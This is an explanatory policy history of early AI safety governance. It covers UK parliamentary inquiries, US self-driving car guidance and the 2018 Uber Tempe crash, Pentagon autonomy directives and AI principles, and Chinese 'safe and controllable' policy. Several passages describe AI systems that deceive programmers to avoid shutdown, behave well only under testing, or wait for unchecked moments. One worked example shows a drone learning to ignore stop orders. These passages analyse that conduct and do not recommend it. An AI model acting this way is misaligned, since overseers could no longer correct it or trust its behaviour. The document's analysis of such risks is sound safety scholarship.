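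The inquiries also framed what might go wrong as accidents. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK gov't & companies urged to actively shape AI’s development* (2018) quotes a passage about whether existing law is adequate if AI systems "malfunction, underperform or otherwise make erroneous decisions". This wording covers a medical program that misses a tumor. It fits less well with a system that excels at a task its owners did not mean to give it, because that system has not malfunctioned or, by its own measure, underperformed.

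The committee also proposed five principles for an AI code. The fifth was that AI should never be given the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This principle is addressed to people who might grant such a power, as a general might by deploying an autonomous weapon. Its mention of deception makes it sound like a response to the long-term worry, but in *Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, nobody grants the system this power. The system deceives its programmers to avoid being shut down because it works out that doing so serves its goal.

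Responses to the report were mostly about its treatment of ethics. The British Academy (2018), the national body for the humanities and social sciences, thought it "absolutely right and proper" to put ethics at the heart of Britain's approach and welcomed the principles. The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, was less positive. It advised the committee to keep an open mind about AI's long-term effects and to talk to Rees. It reminded the peers that Lord Kelvin had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933.

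These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember the famous denials that turned out wrong and forget the many that were right. But they do show that eminent people can be badly mistaken about what is possible in their own field, even shortly before it happens. That is a reason to keep watching, and the White House had at least recommended that the government watch for milestones, despite its doubts about superintelligence.

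The government answered the Lords in June 2018, largely by pointing to bodies it was already creating, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an AI Council and an Office for AI. It refused to change the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system, which covered only systems that could understand "higher-level intent". The peers had objected that other governments used much less demanding definitions. The ministry's definition was a rare case of official British policy describing a machine much more capable than any in use, and it excluded existing weapons.

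The Commons committee quoted people who worried about superintelligence, cited research that came out of that worry, and proposed a commission that could have studied it, but never explained the worry to readers. The Lords committee named the worry and rejected it. Its answer is more useful to a critic, who can ask what would have to change for superintelligence to count as a real risk. The Commons report left the question more open, but readers would need the transcripts to know that there was a question.

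In January 2023 the Commons committee, of which Stringer was still a member, held the first public session of a new inquiry into the governance of AI. The House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2023) lists Osborne as one of the first two witnesses. The other, Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told the committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", according to The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*. Cohen compared training an AI system to training a dog with treats. The dog learns to do what earns a treat, but if it finds the cupboard where its owner keeps them, it can take them without doing anything the owner wanted.

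Almost three years later, in a written answer of December 2025, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan also acknowledged the risk. He wrote that AI models might behave "in unintended ways" and that this could lead to "loss of control over advanced AI systems". He added that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the government's AI Security Institute was gathering evidence on it. The phrase "in unintended ways" would have fitted easily into paragraph 39 of the 2016 Commons report.

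## Automated vehicles as the model for AI safety

American officials used the self-driving car as their concrete example of AI safety. The White House report's chapter on regulation has one case study, on automated vehicles and drones. The 2019 research plan lists federal guidance on automated vehicles among the government's recent work on safety, although the National Science and Technology Council wrote that the plan did not recommend regulatory action.

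Cars were a convenient example for AI safety because everyone knew that they kill people, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) already set standards for them and could recall unsafe ones. The National Science and Technology Council also expected automated cars to become safer than human drivers and perhaps someday to prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year. An official could therefore promote AI and safety with the same policy.

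The case study explains why matching human drivers is hard. A skilled driver sometimes crosses a double yellow line to avoid an accident or get past a double-parked car, so a program that only obeys traffic laws will not drive well. Such situations are rare, but people drive about 100 million miles for every death, so an automated car must handle a great many of them correctly to be as safe. A learning system is more reliable in situations that resemble its training data, and developers have few examples of situations that lead to deaths. Airlines share reports of incidents and near misses, but the car industry had no comparable system. Recommendation 7 was therefore that the Department of Transportation work with companies and researchers on sharing more data.

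### Three rounds of federal guidance

NHTSA published editions of its guidance in September 2016, September 2017 and October 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not require them, reviewed all three in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

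Under the guidance, a developer first defines the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which it is supposed to drive itself. Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, for example, could drive themselves only on streets the company had mapped, at up to 45 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or snow. Uber did not restrict driving at night.

The developer also plans a fallback. If the system fails, the car should reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop. The developer then has to promise only that the car will perform well in its domain and stop safely when something goes wrong, rather than that it can drive anywhere.

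The developer describes its approach to safety in a self-assessment. The 2016 edition listed 15 topics, and the 2017 edition cut them to 12, including crash protection, cybersecurity and how the car detects and responds to objects. In 2016 NHTSA expected these reports to be voluntary but said it might later require them. In 2017 it said that developers did not have to submit one and that it would not approve or reject those it received. The 2018 edition added the department's other transport agencies but kept the reports voluntary.

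*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, from the policy research organization RAND, quotes RAND researcher Nidhi Kalra, who thought the guidelines might be voluntary because officials were unsure which standards to apply and how to test them. That is a fair reason for officials not to write a detailed standard, but a weaker one for not reading the reports and objecting to the bad ones. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2017 to create a national framework and make exemptions from existing rules easier to get, but it never became law.

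### Britain and Germany

Britain also began with voluntary guidance. Its 2015 code of practice let companies test automated cars on public roads without a special permit, as long as they obeyed the law and had a driver or operator ready to take over. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective, which could be very hard.

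Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in June 2017. The change let drivers turn their attention away from the road while the car drove itself, but they had to be ready to take over when the system asked or when circumstances made the need obvious. The law also required a recorder to show whether the person or the system had been driving. It relied on drivers to notice when they needed to take over while their attention was elsewhere, which people do badly.

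A German government ethics commission published 20 rules the same month. One was that authorities should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. This standard is clearer than anything in the American guidance, but a regulator who wanted proof from road tests before licensing a car would have had to wait a very long time.

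### How many miles would prove a car safe

Suppose a fleet of automated cars causes one death per 100 million miles, the same rate as human drivers. The probability that it causes no deaths over *n* miles is about e^(−*n*/100,000,000). A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that its own fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers needs to run it without a death until that probability falls to 5 percent. That takes ln 20, or about 3, times 100 million miles, which is roughly 300 million miles. If one person dies, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

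*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, 24 hours a day, every day of the year, would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Susan Paddock, a statistician at RAND, told Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not support conclusions about safety.

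Good cars would also often fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would fail 95 percent of the time, because someone would probably die within 300 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would fail 78 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe would fail 26 percent of the time.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet that does cause deaths must drive to measure its safety. If its death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating the rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years with the same 100 cars. Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

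Other engineers have disputed these figures. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that RAND and two companies had used the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to reach estimates in the billions of miles. The calculation for a run without deaths does not use that distribution, so the objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contributor to a mailing list on system safety argued that the figure of 400 years was "just silly" because testing need not be limited to 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years.

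A fleet of 100,000 cars can drive the required miles in fewer years, but this is no longer a test before release, because the public is already sharing the road with the cars. If the cars are about as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people will die before researchers have their estimate. Developers also keep changing the software, and after a large change the old miles are weaker evidence about the new version.

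Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them sooner. A fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers, which would take RAND's 100 cars two months. But a car could cause fewer injuries than human drivers and still fail badly in the rare situations that cause deaths. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot programs, with rules that officials would revise as evidence came in. They thought some uncertainty would remain even then.

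### What happened in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. Uber's cars had driven the same 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, for a total of about 560,000 miles, which is less than 0.2 percent of 300 million miles.

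The car's sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
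| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, by turns | Nowhere and along the left lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to allow for a pedestrian trying to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

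The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second whenever an emergency called for hard braking, because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if the strongest braking Uber allowed could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

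The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber turned off whenever its system was driving. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had attributed this partly to Uber's fear of looking worse than its competitors, but the final report gives technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the car's speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

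Uber's design assumed that an attentive person would catch what the software missed. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked up about one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator told investigators that the car's tablet had been the distraction, but the tablet's records did not support this.

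The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor handling of risk among the contributing factors. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves, a problem engineers call automation complacency. The operator had completed the loop 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, and its managers rarely watched recordings from the operator-facing cameras. The investigators also found that the pedestrian had taken methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgment. They criticized Arizona's weak oversight as well.

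Uber had anticipated this situation, although the White House report had described safety mainly as a problem of situations that nobody anticipated. Uber's operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for this with motorized dummies. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the final report that more than 70 percent of American pedestrian deaths happen between intersections. He argued that the event "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was predictable in everything but its time and place. Under Amodei and colleagues' definition it was an accident, since they included even harms that engineers could easily have foreseen.

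### Voluntary oversight after the crash

Uber submitted its first safety self-assessment to NHTSA in November 2018, more than seven months after the woman died. When NTSB published its report a year later, 16 developers had submitted assessments, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. These assessments varied greatly in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. The risk that mattered most in Tempe was an inattentive operator, but NHTSA's guidance had only "encouraged" companies to consider whether monitoring operators was "reasonable and appropriate".

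Arizona required even less. Less than three weeks before the crash, its governor had issued an order that required companies to file a statement about safety only if they tested automated cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it filed nothing. Pennsylvania officials said the crash had significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. Under that guidance, a company testing above 25 miles per hour needed either two people in the front seats or a single operator with extra training.

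California made companies report each year how often their systems had disengaged, either because the operator took over or because the system handed back control. Critics pointed out that a company could improve its figures by making the system less likely to hand back control, which might make the cars more dangerous. This resembles the cleaning robot that covers its camera so that it sees no mess, except that the company, rather than the system, would be gaming the measure.

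NTSB recommended that NHTSA require self-assessments from everyone testing on public roads and evaluate whether their safeguards were good enough. It thought NHTSA could do this without waiting for a standard to measure how well a car perceives the world, because officials could still judge a company's safety plan as a whole. NHTSA (2020) replied in a letter that March. The agency made crash reports compulsory before safety plans, ordering companies in June 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving. This gave it some of the data that the White House report had found missing five years earlier.

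In September 2025 the Department of Transportation announced plans to revise standards written for cars with human drivers, such as those for windshield wipers and gear shifts, with proposals due in 2026. The changes would make it easier to sell cars without a driver's seat, but would not set a standard for how well those cars must drive.

Germany and Britain have moved further from voluntary rules. A 2021 German law allows driverless cars in approved areas if a remote supervisor can switch them off. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, automated cars are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone. In 2026 Britain was still preparing the full system, which ministers planned to have in force in the second half of 2027.

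### How far the comparison with cars goes

One advantage of the car as a model for AI safety is that officials can compare it with human drivers, whose deaths per mile they have counted for decades. Americans still accept a great deal of harm from those drivers. NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on the roads in 2018. An automated car can therefore be worth having without being perfect. A system that writes software for thousands of companies at once has no such baseline, because no person does that job.

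An automated car also has a limited domain. Operators in Tempe could turn on Uber's system only on streets it had mapped. Developers of general-purpose AI, by contrast, want a system that can help with almost any task, including tasks they have not thought of. They can forbid some uses, but they cannot list all the others in advance.

The investigation and the software changes that followed the crash are the strongest part of the model. Independent investigators had records accurate to a tenth of a second, published their findings, and identified the design decisions that had contributed to the crash. Uber changed the software to keep track of an object's previous positions, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided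 the woman. An AI company could keep similar records, and a government could set up a similar board, without settling any argument about superintelligence.

The model is much less helpful with harm that happens before deployment. Uber was still testing its car in Tempe, but the car could hurt a member of the public only because Uber had put it on a public road. Regulators can therefore concentrate on the moment when a car moves from a closed track to public roads. For a capable AI system with network access, there may be no such moment, because it could affect the outside world while its developers were still training or testing it.

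The model also assumes that the system will accept correction. Uber's operators could take over by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob, and the software, which had no reason to keep driving, disengaged at once. The fallback depends on the same assumption, since the car stops as a safe response to trouble. In the off-switch model of Soares and colleagues, the system may have a reason to prevent people from stopping it. The 12 topics in the federal guidance did not cover this possibility, and did not need to for the cars of 2017.

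Three hundred million miles without a death are good evidence of safety only if the car drives the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. People had written that code, and investigators could find it. But if a system had learned by itself to behave well only during tests, more test miles would not reveal the problem.

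Automation complacency applies to far more than cars. Anyone who approves the work of an AI system that is nearly always right will be tempted to stop checking, as the operator in Tempe did. That operator spent about a third of the drive looking down. It was partly bad luck that the software failed during one of those glances, but a system that had a reason to avoid correction could wait until no one was checking.

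## American defense policy: reliable and governable systems

Four years before the White House published its report on AI, the Defense Department had rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The rules do not mention AI, but they aimed to prevent unintended harm.

### Weapons that fire at the wrong thing

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also called Directive 3000.09, is an order to the armed services and the rest of the department. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human help once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

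One of the two purposes of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are uses of force that harm people or damage things the operators did not mean to target, including harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

Most unintended engagements would be accidents in the sense used by Amodei and colleagues. But the directive's list of causes includes jamming, decoys and cyberattacks alongside coding errors and unanticipated situations. Amodei and colleagues put attacks in a separate category, security. Accidents and attacks are harder to separate in war, because the enemy is trying to create the conditions in which a weapon will fail.

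The main rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the other requirements concern testing, training and senior review.

Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and look for unanticipated emergent behavior. The federal research plan later included such behavior in its own list of dangers, taking it from a defense presentation. Testers also have to retest the weapon after every change to its software. To do this, they list the states the weapon can be in, such as searching, tracking and firing, and the possible moves between them. If an update lets a weapon go straight from searching to firing, the testers should find the new path and test it. This method suits software with a manageable number of states, but a neural network retrained on new pictures may start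 to confuse buses with tanks without adding any state.

The services must certify that operators understand what a weapon can and cannot do, including when an enemy interferes with it. The controls must show the weapon's status and give operators clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an attack in the time its operators intended, it must stop or request instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select new targets if it loses contact with its operators.

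Three kinds of weapon can go through the ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle under human supervision, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming a radar.

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the services field them. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision would not need this review, but a drone that hunted tanks by itself would. Officials check the design and test plans at the first review and the test results at the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements, except the legal review, when there is an urgent military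 need.

Human Rights Watch (2013) focused on the dangers of fully autonomous weapons, but it saw positive elements in the directive, including its acknowledgment that failures could lead to unintended engagements.

The directive also aims to prevent "loss of control" of a weapon. Its policy section specifies loss of control "to unauthorized parties", such as a hacker who takes over a drone. Some later passages omit those words but refer back to the same policy. The directive does not discuss a weapon that might itself resist being controlled.

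### What the strategy counted as safety

The directive applied to only a small part of the military's AI. It excluded cyber operations and unarmed vehicles, and it did not cover software for maintenance, personnel or medical decisions. The Navy's Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship that looks for submarines, can use AI but did not need the senior review because it is unarmed. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons also included some without AI, such as two American anti-radar drones canceled in the 1980s.

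The Department of Defense published a summary of its first AI strategy in February 2019. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s First AI Strategy Will Focus on Near-Term Operations — and Safety* (2019) had reported that the strategy would emphasize tools for particular commands and services, so they could start using AI sooner. Four of the summary's five lines of action are about delivering AI for key missions, building shared foundations for its use, training a workforce, and working with companies, universities and allies. The fifth is "leading in military ethics and AI safety".

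Under that line, the department would write ethics principles and fund research on robust, reliable and secure AI and on explaining AI's decisions. It would also promote openness in AI research, argue for global guidelines on military AI, and use AI to reduce civilian casualties.

The last effort treated AI as a source of safety. For example, software might detect a hospital next to a target when a tired analyst had missed it. The department could therefore count wider use of AI as progress on safety. Officials had the same hope for automated cars. None of the six efforts specifically concerned systems with the wrong goals, although research on reliability might cover them.

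### Fifteen months of advice

Klare (2019) recounts in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that the Defense Department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent panel that advises its leaders, for AI ethics principles in 2018. The board, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinized a draft, and the board tested the principles in a classified session and a tabletop exercise.

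Some of the people the Defense Innovation Board consulted knew the arguments about long-term misalignment well. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, took part in the expert sessions, as did Jack Clark and Ed Felten. The Future of Life Institute's *Comments for DIB meeting* (2019) called the board's work a critical next step toward the responsible use of AI.

On October 31, 2019, the Defense Innovation Board approved its *AI Principles*, which lists five principles. AI should be responsible, meaning that people exercise appropriate judgment and remain answerable for what it does. It should be equitable, or free of unintended bias that harms people. The board avoided the word "fair" because the department does not want its fights to be fair. AI should also be traceable, so that technical experts understand how it works and can audit its data and methods. The last two principles, "reliable"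 and "governable", are the closest to what engineers usually mean by safety.

### What "reliable" asks of an engineer

A reliable system has an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and its developers test its safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as anyone uses it. The domain of use resembles the operational design domain of a self-driving car. For example, the maker of a program that finds trucks in aerial photographs might state that it works in deserts, in daylight, and from certain heights, so a commander who wanted to use it over a jungle would know that nobody had tested it there.

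In a long supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board acknowledged how hard it is to test AI systems. The board shared the doubts of the Commons committee's witnesses about verifying a system that keeps learning, and added that the domain of such a system is hard to define. Some checks would have to run while the system operated. Even a model that stops learning before deployment needs new techniques. When software makes predictions from a constant flow of new data, testers may have no correct answers to compare its output with. In the same passage, the board says testers should look out for "mis-specifying a goal or value-function", but does not explain how they would find it.

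Combining systems makes testing harder still. If ten systems can each be in ten states, they have 10 billion combinations, and a tester who checked one every second would need about 317 years to check them all. The board acknowledged that adequate testing of combined systems "may in fact be impossible".

The MITRE Corporation assessed the department's testing for the board and found that the department lacked tools for validating machine learning models, and that DARPA had no program focused on testing AI. Companies often try two versions of a product on live users to see which works better, but MITRE warned that testing military systems this way would expose soldiers to unnecessary risk.

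The board also thought that the department might sometimes want AI to be unpredictable, because a surprising move can defeat an enemy. It mentioned systems that enable "ruses and deception". When such a system does something strange in a test, testers have to decide whether it is a malfunction or a useful tactic, and they may not find out before the system is used in combat.

### What "governable" asks of an engineer

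The 2016 White House report had used "governable" for AI systems in general. Under the board's more specific definition, a governable system can detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and people or an automatic mechanism can disengage or deactivate it if it shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

The board mentioned escalation because it feared a "flash war". Suppose two countries have software that answers a cyberattack by disabling the computers it came from. One program mistakes a harmless scan for an attack and responds, the other responds to that, and both militaries lose important networks before anyone can intervene. Stock exchanges already stopped trading automatically when prices reached a set threshold. The board suggested comparable limits for military AI, such as caps on the force a system can use, separation between cyber systems, and extra authorizations.

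The supporting document advises engineers to start by listing the ways a system might fail, including through "the ability of the system to modify itself". The system should recognize when it does not know something or has left its domain of use, and then ask a person for help or halt, depending on the task. Engineers should also isolate the system's parts so that one failure does not spread to the rest.

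Finally, the design should allow "safe interruptibility" where appropriate. The board cited Orseau and Armstrong's "kill switch" research, which the Commons committee had also mentioned, and later work that extended it to groups of learning systems.

The members debated this principle before they voted. According to Defense Daily, the computer theorist Danny Hillis thought the biggest problem with AI systems was that they could behave in ways that are "very difficult for the designer to predict". Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reported that the board had strongly urged the department to make sure it could shut AI systems off.

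The text they approved was more cautious than that headline. In a footnote, the board discussed whether people should be able to disable every AI system completely. The department already had non-AI weapons that nobody could turn off or recall after a certain point, and the board worried that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the military. But it added that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and gave this as the reason for the principle's wording.

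Few official documents of the period came so close to the long-term concern that AI systems might resist correction. But the footnote doesn't explain why a system would disobey, and the supporting document doesn't discuss general AI. It calls the speed and direction of AI progress "highly uncertain" and says it is unclear what the field will look like even in a decade. That view was easier to defend than the White House's confidence that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years.

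Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which sent Congress an interim report a few days after the board's vote. Its five lines of effort were research, military and intelligence uses of AI, talent, protecting America's technological advantages, and cooperation with allies.

### What the department changed

Tucker (2020), in *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI*, reported on February 18, 2020 that the department would follow the board's draft closely. It did so on February 24, as the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* announced, but with several changes:

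| Principle | The board's wording, October 2019 | The department's wording, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the system | "relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | avoids "unintended harm or disruption" | avoids "unintended consequences" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
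| Governable | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

The most contentious change was the removal of "human or automated". Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) described the board's phrase as a compromise over whether to require explicitly that people be able to switch a system off. The department's version does not specify who or what does the switching off. But because the board had written "or", an automatic mechanism alone would have met its standard too, so neither version guarantees that a person can stop the system.

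Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told reporters that lawyers had made most of the changes and that the text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's version. He also pointed out that "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts". PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* quotes him as saying that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behavior.

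Without the word "escalatory", the principle still covers unintended escalation as a form of unintended behavior, but it no longer identifies escalation as the first danger engineers should look for.

The change from "robustness" to "effectiveness" got less attention but may matter more for safety. A truck-finding program is effective if it finds trucks, and robust if it still finds them in fog, through a dirty lens, or when an enemy has painted misleading patterns on their roofs. A developer could show effectiveness with good results in ordinary conditions, which is usually easier than showing robustness.

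### When a weapon should doubt a stop order

The duty to switch off a misbehaving system sounds much like what Soares and colleagues wanted, but the board and the department mostly assumed that the system would stop when told to. This was reasonable for the AI of 2019, since a program that labels photographs, for example, does not make plans that a shutdown would disrupt.

Military systems pose an additional difficulty because their designers sometimes want them to ignore an order to stop. An enemy who could send a false stop signal could disarm a whole fleet of drones, so the 2012 directive required protection against tampering.

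Suppose engineers train a drone with a scoring system that gives it 100 points for completing its mission, 0 for obeying a stop order, and −300 for ignoring a genuine one. If a stop order has a probability *g* of being genuine, ignoring it earns 100(1 − *g*) − 300*g* points on average, which is more than the drone gets for stopping whenever *g* is below 25 percent. If the enemy side forged nine out of ten stop orders in training exercises, the drone would earn an average of 60 points by ignoring them. It would learn to keep going, and a commander who later tried to stop it might fail.

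Here a system resists correction because of an ordinary design choice, without being very intelligent. The usual remedy, a coded signal that the enemy cannot forge, works if the drone's only problem is verifying who sent the order. A better code would not help in the case Soares and colleagues modeled, where the order's authenticity is not in question.

A switch that cuts power to a drone's motor is more reliable because it does not depend on the software to carry out the shutdown. It stays reliable only while the software cannot disable the switch or stop people from using it. The board's advice on isolation could help prevent such interference, even by very capable systems. But the principle also relies on someone or something detecting the unintended behavior, which is much harder if the system has a reason to hide it.

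### Principles without tests

Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that the board's recommendations were non-binding, although it expected the department to carry out many of them. After the department adopted the principles, an Associated Press report published in Fortune, *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), judged that they fell short of stronger restrictions. The principles set no minimum level of reliability and do not specify how quickly a system must disengage or how often it may fail to, so a developer could claim to follow them after very little testing.

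An American delegation had answered a similar criticism in 2016, when it defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" at international talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that no single standard could fit every weapon, because the right amount of judgment depends on circumstances such as what the weapon does and how close civilians are. It added that policy needed to be flexible because engineers would keep inventing things. The board quoted this answer with approval and extended it to other uses of AI.

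The argument is a good reason not to set one number for the whole department, because a program that schedules repairs can acceptably fail far more often than one that guides missiles. It is a weaker reason for having no numbers at all, since the department could require each program's manager to write down a failure rate and prove that the system meets it. The board's recommendations went partway toward this by calling for reliability benchmarks, better testing methods, and a ranking of AI uses by risk.

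Shanahan answered that the detailed work would come next. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had hired an ethicist and was developing technical safeguards, training and rules for buying AI.

The 2012 directive names the officials who must approve a weapon, specifies what they must check, and requires them to check twice. These requirements make it more enforceable than the much looser principles that applied to most military AI, which was outside the directive's scope.

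### The directive and the principles after 2020

The Department of Defense replaced the directive in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the aim of reducing failures that lead to unintended engagements and creates a working group on autonomous weapons. It also requires AI in these weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, which put those principles in a binding order, at least for weapons. According to the department, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the directive, cited "dramatic advances in technology" as a reason for the update.

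*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) called the Defense Department's revised policy on autonomous weapons the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the revision did not radically change the old policy and called the new version an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

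The department's website now keeps the 2020 announcement in a "historical collection", with a warning that some information may be outdated. The warning does not mean the department has withdrawn the principles. In December 2025, Congress separately created a steering committee on general AI under the Secretary of Defense.

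## "Safe and controllable" AI in Chinese official documents

The American principle of governable AI mainly concerned switching off a system that misbehaves. Chinese officials used a phrase that sounds similar in English, *anquan kekong* (安全可控), which translators usually render as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". It has appeared throughout China's AI policy since 2017, but it does not always refer to human control of an AI system.

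### What the phrase can mean

*Anquan* covers both safety and security, so it applies to both seat belts and passwords. *Kekong* means "controllable", but the phrase does not specify who should have control, or over what.

Older Chinese technology policy usually called for China to control the technology it depends on. The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote in a 2006 plan that "real core technologies cannot be bought" in areas vital to the economy and national security, according to the Center for Strategic Translation. Xi Jinping has argued that China should adopt foreign technology only if it is "controllable", as Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) notes. A chip is controllable in this sense if no foreign government can cut off the supply or use the chip to spy.

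Suppose a Chinese hospital uses American chips to run a program that looks for tumors. Switching to Chinese chips would make the system more controllable in the older sense, but the program would still miss the same tumors. An engineer who wanted to help doctors catch its mistakes would test the program instead of replacing the chips.

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 can be read in both senses. One passage lists AI's possible effects on jobs, law, privacy and international relations, then calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. An official would probably respond by funding testing and supervision. Another passage calls for China to occupy the "technological commanding heights" and keep applications "secure and controllable". Beside a goal of beating foreign competitors, "secure and controllable" could easily mean that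 the applications should run on Chinese technology, and an official who read it that way would fund chip factories.

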